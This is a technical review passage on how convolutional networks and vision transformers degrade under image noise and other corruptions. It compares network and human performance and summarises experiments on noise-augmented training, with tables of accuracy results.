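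The preference also varies among transformers. According to *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), the standard base-size transformer beats a ResNet on low-frequency content and trails it on high-frequency content. Three later designs, with convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales, use high frequencies better than the standard transformer. That ability may also make them more vulnerable, since *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that adding convolutional modules to transformers made them less robust to high-frequency adversarial perturbations.

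Training can also shift a network's sensitivity without a change in architecture. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a vision transformer on coarse images first and detailed ones later. Its heat map showed fewer errors than with the usual training at low to middle frequencies, but more in a band between the middle and high frequencies. A transformer's weaker reliance on fine detail should help against white noise, which has much of its power at the highest frequencies. The same network may have no advantage, or even a disadvantage, against noise that varies slowly across the image.

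## Measurements inside networks and comparisons with people

Researchers compare a network's internal responses to clean and noisy copies of the same image to find where in the network the noise does its damage, which they can't determine from accuracy alone. Other experiments give people and networks the same noisy images, which shows how much of the networks' accuracy loss a better visual system could avoid.

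### The first and last layers of VGG-16

Dodge and Karam examined how VGG-16's first and last convolutional layers responded to one photograph of a Persian cat. The network labelled the clean photograph correctly but called a blurred copy a "toy poodle" and a noisy copy a "chow-chow". They give the noise as a variance of 50 on the 0–255 scale, or σ = 0.028. Their main tests used standard deviations such as 50, so they may have meant a standard deviation of 50 here too, or σ = 0.20.

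Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly but changed the last layer's a lot. Noise activated many first-layer filters. The last layer's responses to the noisy picture looked less noisy but were still very different from its responses to the clean picture.

The spectra of blur and noise can explain the contrast in the first layer. Blur mostly weakens responses to edges already in the picture. Filters for fine detail respond to white noise everywhere, including smooth areas where a clean picture produces almost no response. Later layers average out some of these extra responses, which would make the last layer look smoother without correcting its errors.

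This evidence is thin because it comes from one picture that Dodge and Karam judged by eye. It also can't show which first-layer changes caused the changes in the last layer. Later layers could cancel the most visible noise and amplify something too faint to notice, as they seem to have done with blur.

*Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* replaces judgement by eye with a measurement of the distance between each filter's responses to clean and noisy images. It then ranks the filters using the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. The method needs no labels, and a variant works even when the clean and noisy images show different things. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the predicted label, because much of the change in a filter's response could be harmless, like the part of the noise that runs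 parallel to a decision boundary.

### Replacing noisy responses with clean ones

Borkar and Karam measured each filter's effect on accuracy directly:

1. Run the network on a clean image and store one filter's output.
2. Run it on the distorted copy, but replace that filter's output with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation, and check the label.
4. Repeat this for 5,000 ImageNet images and for every filter.

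A filter's correction priority is the accuracy with the replacement minus the accuracy without it. Borkar and Karam ranked the filters of AlexNet and ResNet-18 by this measure, separately for white Gaussian noise and for blur.

In each layer of AlexNet, some filters account for more of the lost accuracy than others. Replacing the outputs of the top half of the filters in any one layer recovered much of the loss. Replacing all the outputs in a layer would recover all of it, because AlexNet has no skip connections and the later layers receive no other input.

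AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters either detect edges and stripes, mostly regardless of colour, or respond to blobs of particular colours. The half most susceptible to blur were mainly edge and stripe filters, while the half most susceptible to noise were a mixture of both kinds. Blur removes edges but leaves broad areas of colour almost unchanged. The noise is independent in each colour channel, so it disturbs colours as well as edges.

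Because the replacement changes one filter's output and leaves the rest of its layer alone, any gain in accuracy comes from that change. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of responses. However, the priority depends on both how badly noise damages a filter and how much the network relies on it, so an important filter could rank high even if noise damaged all filters equally. The sum of the gains from replacing filters one at a time also may not equal the gain from replacing them together, since two filters may carry the same information.

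#### Learning to correct the worst filters

In real use there is no clean copy of the image, so Borkar and Karam trained small "correction units" to estimate the clean outputs. Each unit is a stack of convolutional layers with a skip connection, placed after a layer's most susceptible filters. In AlexNet, the units corrected 75% of the filters in the first two convolutional layers and 50% in the other three. The original weights stayed fixed while the units trained on a mix of clean and distorted images.

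| Average accuracy | AlexNet, noise | AlexNet, blur | ResNet-18, noise | ResNet-18, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23.8% | 23.1% | 32.6% | 38.4% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 48.9% | 46.0% | 59.7% | 56.2% |
| Correction units | 50.9% | 50.7% | 60.6% | 58.1% |

The units recovered about four fifths of the accuracy that AlexNet had lost to noise. They did slightly better than fine-tuning the whole network on the same kinds of images, and they had 2.8 million trainable weights instead of 61 million.

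Borkar and Karam also trained correction units on the least susceptible filters, to check whether adding layers anywhere would help as much. Correcting the most susceptible half of a layer's filters worked better than correcting the least susceptible three quarters, so the ranking identifies the filters where correction helps most.

On another dataset, Caltech-101, the corrected features also raised the average accuracy of linear classifiers on noisy images from 34.2% to 80.3%, close to the level on clean images. The noisy images must therefore still have contained most of the information needed to classify them.

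Noise can also be reduced before the image reaches the network. When Borkar and Karam put BM3D, a standard denoising method that requires the noise level as an input, in front of the unmodified AlexNet, accuracy on noisy images rose to 50.3%, almost as high as with correction units in all five convolutional layers. A deblurring method used in the same way slightly lowered accuracy on blurred images, to 21.9%.

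### How classes break up in a vision transformer

Individual filters are less informative about whether the network still groups images by class. To study this grouping, Athreya and Rosen (2025, *HOLE*) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. They recorded an activation vector for each of 200 test images, 20 per class, at each of the model's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

The distance between two images is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. Athreya and Rosen link every pair of images closer than a threshold, and images that are linked directly or through others form a cluster. At a threshold of zero, every image is alone. Raising the threshold merges clusters until only one remains. Two measures describe the result at a given threshold:

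- Global purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster. It falls when different classes mix.
- Per-class purity is the share of a class's images that are in its largest single cluster, averaged over the classes. It falls when classes break up, and can't go below 0.05 with 20 images per class.

On clean images, the classes form clusters only near the end of the network. Per-class purity is at most 0.07 in layers 0 to 6, but it is 0.23 at layer 9, 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

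Athreya and Rosen then used four corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and measured the clusters at layer 11. The values are averages over three random draws of images.

| Corruption and severity | Accuracy | Clusters | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 33 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.37 |
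| Motion blur, 1 | 93.8% | 34 | 0.84 |
| Motion blur, 3 | 85.7% | 76 | 0.62 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.52 |
| Fog, 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 0.88 |
| Fog, 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 0.83 |
| Fog, 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression, 1 | 89.2% | 57 | 0.73 |
| JPEG compression, 3 | 85.2% | 77 | 0.64 |
| JPEG compression, 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.56 |

The strongest noise nearly quadrupled the number of clusters and cut per-class purity by more than half, while global purity fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption breaks classes into fragments rather than merging them.

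Other corruptions cause this breaking up too. Motion blur and JPEG compression at severity 3 give almost the same accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%), number of clusters (76 and 77) and per-class purity (0.62 and 0.64). Fog at severity 5 gives results close to those for noise at severity 3. The number of clusters seems to depend mainly on how much accuracy the network has lost, and much less on whether the corruption affects high or low frequencies.

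The pieces are also mostly single images. With a per-class purity of 0.37, each class's largest piece has about 7.4 of its 20 images. If these ten pieces are separate clusters, they hold about 74 images, and the other 126 are spread over 118 clusters, so nearly all of those clusters contain a single image.

A cluster of one image is always pure, which makes global purity a poor test of whether classes mix. At 68.3% accuracy, the network mislabels about 63 of the 200 images, but a global purity of 0.95 means only about ten are in a cluster where another class has the majority. Most of the mislabelled images must therefore be alone or still grouped with their own class, so the classes don't merge into large mixed clusters.

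#### Two tests with σ = 0.1

Athreya and Rosen also tested the transformer with their own Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and report that classes merged at lower thresholds than on clean images. Classes can merge at lower thresholds even as they break up, because noise can move many images away from their class while leaving a few between two classes, and one chain of close neighbours is enough to link two clusters. The paper's diagrams for this test leave out very small clusters, so isolated images don't appear.

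The difference in accuracy is harder to explain. The transformer scored 91.5% in this test but only 68.3% at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, which has the same σ. One possible reason is that Athreya and Rosen added their noise after enlarging the pictures. The transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10 pictures have to be made seven times wider and taller. CIFAR-10-C adds noise before this step, and enlarging the picture spreads each random value over about 7 by 7 pixels. Noise added afterwards stays independent from pixel to pixel, so the network could average it out much better. Another possibility is that they added the noise on the normalised scale, where the same σ means weaker noise.

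A ResNet-50 fell from 89.5% to 63.0% in the same test. It was trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and the transformer on 5,000, and the two models started from different pretrained weights, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture.

#### What the clusters can show about cause

These measurements compare clean and corrupted features without changing anything inside the network, so they can't show that the breakup of clusters causes the errors. Both could result from the same earlier damage. Clusters can also change with little effect on accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen rounded the transformer's weights to 8 bits, per-class purity at layer 11 fell from 0.85 to 0.80, but accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%.

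Small differences in the number of clusters mean little. In ten random draws of clean images, measured at a different threshold, the number ranged from 18 to 52, while accuracy stayed between 95% and 98%. The results for corrupted images all come from layer 11, so they don't show at which depth the damage starts.

### People and networks in the same noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of these comparisons with people. It compares them with ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 on images changed in twelve ways, and covers 82,880 trials.

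Each picture showed an object from one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. It appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image intended to stop the brain from processing the picture further. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer.

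People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with added noise, blur and rotation.

The added noise differed from white Gaussian noise in three ways:

- It was uniform, with every value between −w and w equally likely, which gives it a standard deviation of w/√3. This probably matters little, given Rusak and colleagues' results for the two kinds of noise.
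- The pictures were grey, so the networks received identical noise in all three colour channels and couldn't average it across them.
- The pictures had only 30% of their original contrast. At w = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, but relative to the picture it is as strong as σ = 0.19 at full contrast.

The 2018 paper plots accuracy under noise. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives exact figures. It tested GoogLeNet and two older networks. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%.

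| | No noise | w = 0.1 | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 80.5% | 75.1% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 49% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 42% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 28% |

On images without noise, VGG-16 was more accurate than people, so people's advantage in noise doesn't come from recognising the objects better in general. The short viewing time probably lowered people's accuracy in every condition.

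People's accuracy fell to 45.6% at noise level w = 0.35 and to 16.8% at w = 0.6. The networks' accuracy fell to roughly 45.6% at w = 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet, so people tolerated between 3.5 and 6 times as much noise.

People also did much better than the networks on "eidolons", computer-generated distortions that people are very unlikely to have seen before, so a lifetime of practice with rain, snow and poor light may not fully explain their advantage. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people perceive noise as a layer in front of the object, while the networks treat it as part of the object's texture. The architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since a ResNet-50 trained on this noise classified images containing it more accurately than people did.

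### The drift towards a few categories

People and networks also make different mistakes. In strong noise, people still spread their answers over all 16 categories, while each network gave the same answer to most pictures. At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 also answered "bottle" almost every time in strong noise.

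Geirhos and colleagues measured this drift by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each category. Sixteen equally common answers give 4 bits, and a single answer gives 0. AlexNet's 92.3% for one category means an entropy of at most 0.69 bits. At w = 0.6 and above, the entropy for AlexNet and GoogLeNet was close to 0.

The favoured category changes with the distortion and isn't simply the most common one in the training data. ResNet-152 answered mostly "dog" or "bird" when the researchers scrambled the phases of the image's Fourier components.

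Noise raises the average output of ReLU units, which may contribute to the drift. If so, strong noise would push the features of every picture in roughly the same direction, and the network would predict the same class each time. None of these experiments tests this mechanism directly.

The drift towards one class looks like the opposite of what Athreya and Rosen saw, where images moved apart. The two results may reflect different stages of degradation, since their transformer still classified about two thirds of images correctly in the strongest noise, while AlexNet and GoogLeNet performed at chance at w = 0.35. The networks and images also differed, so the evidence doesn't show whether one stage leads to the other.

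A network's confidence doesn't reliably indicate the drift. Geirhos and colleagues found that all three networks became less certain as uniform noise increased, but more certain again at some of the highest levels. Forcing a network to spread its answers doesn't help. The researchers flattened a ResNet-50's probabilities until answers drawn at random from them were as varied as people's. Accuracy at w = 0.1 then fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

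People and networks make different errors on noisy images, even at equal accuracy. In the 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues gave people stronger noise than the networks so that both had about the same accuracy. Errors were similar with little or no noise but diverged as noise increased, mainly because the networks increasingly favoured a few categories.

### Whether newer networks have closed the gap

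All the networks in these two studies date from 2012 to 2015. Subramanian and colleagues tested newer networks too, and all were vulnerable to a wider range of noise frequencies than people are. But a network could have this weakness and still be more accurate than people in white noise.

A rough comparison suggests that the best newer networks are at least as accurate as the people in these experiments. The top model in Kim and colleagues' tables scored 77.5% with σ between 0.2 and 0.44. Its pictures were in colour, and averaging independent noise over three channels lowers σ by up to 42%, to between 0.12 and 0.25. People scored 75.1% in noise equivalent to σ = 0.19, choosing from 16 categories rather than the network's 1,000. However, they saw each picture at low contrast and for only a fifth of a second, and longer viewing might raise their accuracy. A fair comparison would need the same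 pictures, noise and categories for both.

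## Experiments that train networks on noisy images

Almost all the networks discussed so far were trained only on clean images, so their errors on noisy images have two possible causes. The architecture may be unable to separate an object from noise, or training on clean images may not have taught the network to do so. Training the same architecture on noisy images helps distinguish these causes.

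Training on noisy images greatly improves accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10. The wide 28-layer residual network in the push-pull experiments was 18.6% accurate at σ = 0.14. Ford and colleagues trained a network of the same design on images with σ = 0.15, and it was 77.5% accurate on test images with the same noise. No change of architecture in the earlier experiments improved accuracy nearly as much, so most of the weakness came from what the network had learned.

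### How noise augmentation works

Researchers add new random noise to an image each time the network trains on it, and keep the correct label. Some fix σ, while others draw it from a range. In their main experiments, Ford and colleagues drew σ uniformly between 0 and an upper bound, so their network "trained at σ = 0.4" was trained on noise with an average σ of 0.2. Many researchers also leave some images clean.

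For small σ, noise augmentation resembles a penalty on the Jacobian J, the network's matrix of derivatives. If the loss is the squared distance between the output f(x) and the target y, a linear approximation gives

E‖f(x + η) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖².

Training on noisy images then has the same effect as training on clean ones while keeping ‖J‖ small. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends this analysis to noise added inside the network, where the extra loss depends on the output's derivatives with respect to each layer.

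The approximation explains little of the benefit at the noise levels researchers use. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) penalised the gradient directly and tuned the penalty's strength. On noisy images, this helped much less than noise augmentation, so training with larger σ must do more than reduce sensitivity around the clean image.

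### Gains and losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 from scratch on images with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4, and compared it with the same network trained on clean images. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities of each corruption. They applied the corruptions in memory to avoid the JPEG compression of the published files.

| | Ordinary training | Noise training | Change (points) |
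|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% | 74.2% | −1.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast loss | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |

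The gain on impulse noise is as large as the gain on Gaussian noise, although the training images contained no impulse noise. The other large gains are on corruptions that damage fine detail, which fits the finding that noise training makes networks rely more on low frequencies.

The accuracy losses on fog and reduced contrast grow with severity. The noise-trained network was 2 points worse in the lightest fog and 11 points worse in the thickest. The losses were much larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at the most severe contrast reduction fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 19.4% with noise training at σ up to 0.1.

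On the published ImageNet-C files, however, the losses on fog and contrast almost disappear. The JPEG compression of these files lowers the ordinary network's accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 52.4%, but the noise-trained network's only from 54.0% to 52.3%. Noise training made the network more tolerant of compression, which seems to offset its weakness in fog. Testing only on the published files would have hidden that weakness.

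Noise training can raise or lower accuracy on other corruptions, depending on the strength of the noise. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, excluding Gaussian noise, was 76.3% without noise training, 81.2% with σ up to 0.1, and 74.7% with σ up to 0.4.

### The errors that remain

Networks trained on noisy images still make many more mistakes on noisy images than on clean ones. The next table gives accuracies for WideResNets that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

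| σ | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network correctly classifies 99.9% of the noisy training images. It may have done this by memorising the 50,000 underlying images, which is easier than learning to classify any noisy image. It can't have memorised the noise patterns, because the noise was new each time. The result therefore shows that the architecture has enough capacity to fit noisy images, but not that it can learn a rule that works equally well on new ones.

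On ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as noise increased, unlike on CIFAR-10. It was 15.6 points for the network trained and tested on clean images, 13.1 points in noise at σ = 0.4, and 11.2 points at σ = 0.8. ImageNet has over a million training pictures, which makes them harder to memorise, so more training pictures might reduce the gap on CIFAR-10. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because strong noise can hide the details that separate two classes, but these experiments don't measure how many.

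### Choosing σ and the share of noisy images

A network trained at a single σ can become too specialised to that noise level, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss on test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both cleaner and noisier images.

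This can happen because noise vectors drawn at a single σ all have nearly the same length, here about 2.8. The training images therefore constrain the network at that distance from the clean image but not closer, where the clean image and its less noisy copies lie.

Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed the problem. At σ = 0.1, this gave 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% when every training image was noisy and 74.6% for ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images was 93.2%, slightly above the 92.5% with noise on every image but below the 95.1% of ordinary training.

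Some results from Rusak and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of clean images and a single σ can still leave a network vulnerable to noise levels in between. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with half of the images clean and half at σ = 0.5. Noise at that level has an average length of about 135 after clipping, but the median length that caused an error was 74.8. A network fine-tuned on five values of σ from 0.08 to 0.38 was far more robust to intermediate noise, with a median of 130.1, even though its strongest training noise was weaker.

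In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that VGG-19 also needs clean images in its training set. They measured noise by the share of signal in the image, from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). Training at one noise level made the network more robust at that level but less accurate on clean images. Adding clean images to the training set restored most of the lost accuracy. The best results came from training at a signal share of 0.2, and at 0.1 the task became too hard to learn well.

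Making a small share of the training images noisy gives most of the gain in robustness to noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* varied that share from 0% to 100% in nine steps, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Each result is an average of ten training runs. Accuracy on noisy test images rose steeply when only 5% of the training images were noisy, and levelled off at about 10%, or 4,500 images. As the share grew, clean accuracy stayed roughly constant at σ = 0.1 but fell at σ = 0.3 and 0.5.

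The same pattern appeared with strong salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Accuracy on images with this noise rose from about 25% to 91% when 10–20% of the training images contained it. But every noisy test in this study used the same type and strength of noise as in training, so the 10% figure may not apply to other corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. They suggest that networks can memorise rare kinds of training examples, so a few noisy images are enough to keep the error low.

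### The dispute over transfer

Researchers disagree about whether training a network on one kind of noise helps it with corruptions it hasn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using images from 16 categories and the same distortion strengths as in their tests. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

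Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise classified only 11–14% of images correctly when tested on the missing noise. Chance accuracy was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%.

Rusak and colleagues replied that noise training transfers well if σ is chosen well. Training a ResNet-50 on noise with σ = 0.5 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed its accuracy on clean images (76.1% to 75.9%). They argue that Geirhos and colleagues used far too much noise, which made the networks specialise in it, and that Ford and colleagues used too little, which left the training images too similar to clean ones.

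The next table separates the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C from the other twelve to test this explanation. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the published files before and after noise training.

| Network and training noise | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, Ford and colleagues, σ up to 0.4 | 35% → 39% | 39% → 43% |
| Inception v3, Rusak and colleagues, σ = 0.4 | 40% → 60% | 42% → 47% |
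| ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 27% → 58% | 42% → 47% |
| ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues, five values of σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 27% → 65% | 42% → 45% |

The two studies found similar gains on corruptions other than noise, where Inception v3 improved by about 4 points with one method and 5 with the other. They differ widely on the noise corruptions, where Ford and colleagues' network performed poorly on compressed noise.

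Low σ probably didn't cause that trouble. The ResNet-50 in the last row was trained with the same average σ, about 0.2, and had the highest accuracy on compressed noise. The remaining differences are the architecture, the clean half of each batch, and the starting point. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on clean images, and got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Their noise-trained Inception v3 also became slightly more accurate on clean images, fog and contrast, so noise training doesn't always reduce accuracy on these.

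Training on noise mostly improves accuracy on other corruptions that affect fine detail. For the ResNet-50 trained with σ = 0.5, accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points on glass blur, defocus blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, didn't change on brightness or contrast, and fell by 2 points on fog.

The noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments was much stronger. Because their pictures had low contrast, uniform noise with a width of 0.35 was as strong relative to the image as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.67 at full contrast, and a width of 0.6 was as strong as σ = 1.15. ImageNet-C also averages over mild and severe corruptions, so a partial improvement raises the score. On a single test with strong noise, a network may stay near chance even if it has improved on milder noise.

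But strong training noise doesn't always prevent transfer. Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise at a signal share of 0.2, below the 0.255 that people needed for 50% accuracy. The network did much better than an ordinary one in salt-and-pepper noise made by the same method as Geirhos and colleagues used. It also started from pretrained weights, so good initial weights and plenty of clean images may matter as much as σ.

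Transfer was weaker between kinds of noise with different spectra. When Jang and colleagues trained networks on only white noise or only correlated noise with the spectrum of a photograph, accuracy improved only on the kind used in training. A network trained on clean pictures and both kinds of noise became robust to both. The same network design, retrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, also did better than an ordinary VGG-19 on 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and equally well on 102 without bad weather. Since training included both kinds of noise, white noise alone may not produce this benefit.

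Mintun and colleagues propose that training on altered images helps when some of them look similar to the corrupted test images, a rule that fits most of these results. They represented each alteration by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer. For each of 512 combinations of training alterations, they measured the distance from a test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled alterations. Shorter distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though not for brightness.

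*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that when noise is added inside the network, the best strength depends on how the test image is altered. Training on more varied images now gives better overall results than training with noise alone. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C by adding computer-generated images to the training data and repainting images in different artistic styles.

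### What changes inside the network

Jang and colleagues also examined where in VGG-19 noise training improves robustness. For each layer, they measured how much signal a noisy picture needed for the layer's response to have a correlation of 0.5 with its response to the clean picture. In the ordinary network, the required signal rose from layer to layer, so noise did more damage in later layers. After noise training, later layers needed less signal than earlier ones in white noise, and almost the same amount in correlated noise.

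Averaging would produce this result, since it removes white noise much better than correlated noise. The noise-trained VGG-19 has the same layers as the ordinary one, so the architecture could always have averaged out more of the noise, but training on clean images didn't teach it to.

Most of the improvement came after the first few layers. The two networks needed similar amounts of signal until about the fourth convolutional layer, and the first layer's weights hardly changed. A better stem is therefore not the only way to make a network robust, although Heravi and colleagues saw first-layer filters change when they fine-tuned smaller networks on noise.

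### Whether noise training narrows the gap between architectures

If architectures degrade differently partly because of what they happen to learn from clean images, training on noisy images should reduce the differences. Three pairs of convolutional networks allow a rough test of this. The first two comparisons use the published ImageNet-C files, and the third uses Borkar and Karam's fine-tuning experiments. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

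| | Clean, before | In noise, before | In noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 76.1% | 29% | 58% |
| Inception v3, Gaussian noise | 77.2% | 42% | 62% |
| ResNet-50, three kinds of noise | 76.1% | 27% | 65% |
| DenseNet-121, three kinds of noise | 74.4% | 35% | 64% |
| AlexNet, Gaussian noise | 56.9% | 24% | 49% |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian noise | 69.1% | 33% | 60% |

When Rusak and colleagues trained the first pair at σ = 0.5, Inception v3's lead shrank from 13 points to about 4. They trained the second pair against learned harmful noise, and DenseNet-121's lead of about 8 points disappeared. The gap between AlexNet and ResNet-18, however, grew from 9 points to 11.

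In all three pairs, the gap was closer to the gap on clean images after noise training than before. Noise training may therefore remove differences specific to noise and leave differences in general ability. Three pairs are too few to establish this, and the pretrained networks differed in their original training recipes.

In *Robustness of Deep Learning Architectures with Respect to Training Data Variation*, Bartschat, Unger and colleagues (2018) built three small CIFAR-10 networks from the building blocks of ResNet, Inception and ResNeXt (a ResNet variant with many parallel paths). They used the same training procedure to train each network on clean images and at six noise levels. All three behaved similarly at every level. Above the mildest levels, each network was most accurate on images with a given amount of noise when it had been trained on a similar amount.

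The three networks were already alike when trained on clean images, so noise training had no gap to narrow. All three had skip connections and max pooling, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of either. Jang and colleagues compared more varied designs and found that AlexNet and ResNet-152 improved in much the same way as VGG-19. None of these comparisons includes a fully connected network or a vision transformer.
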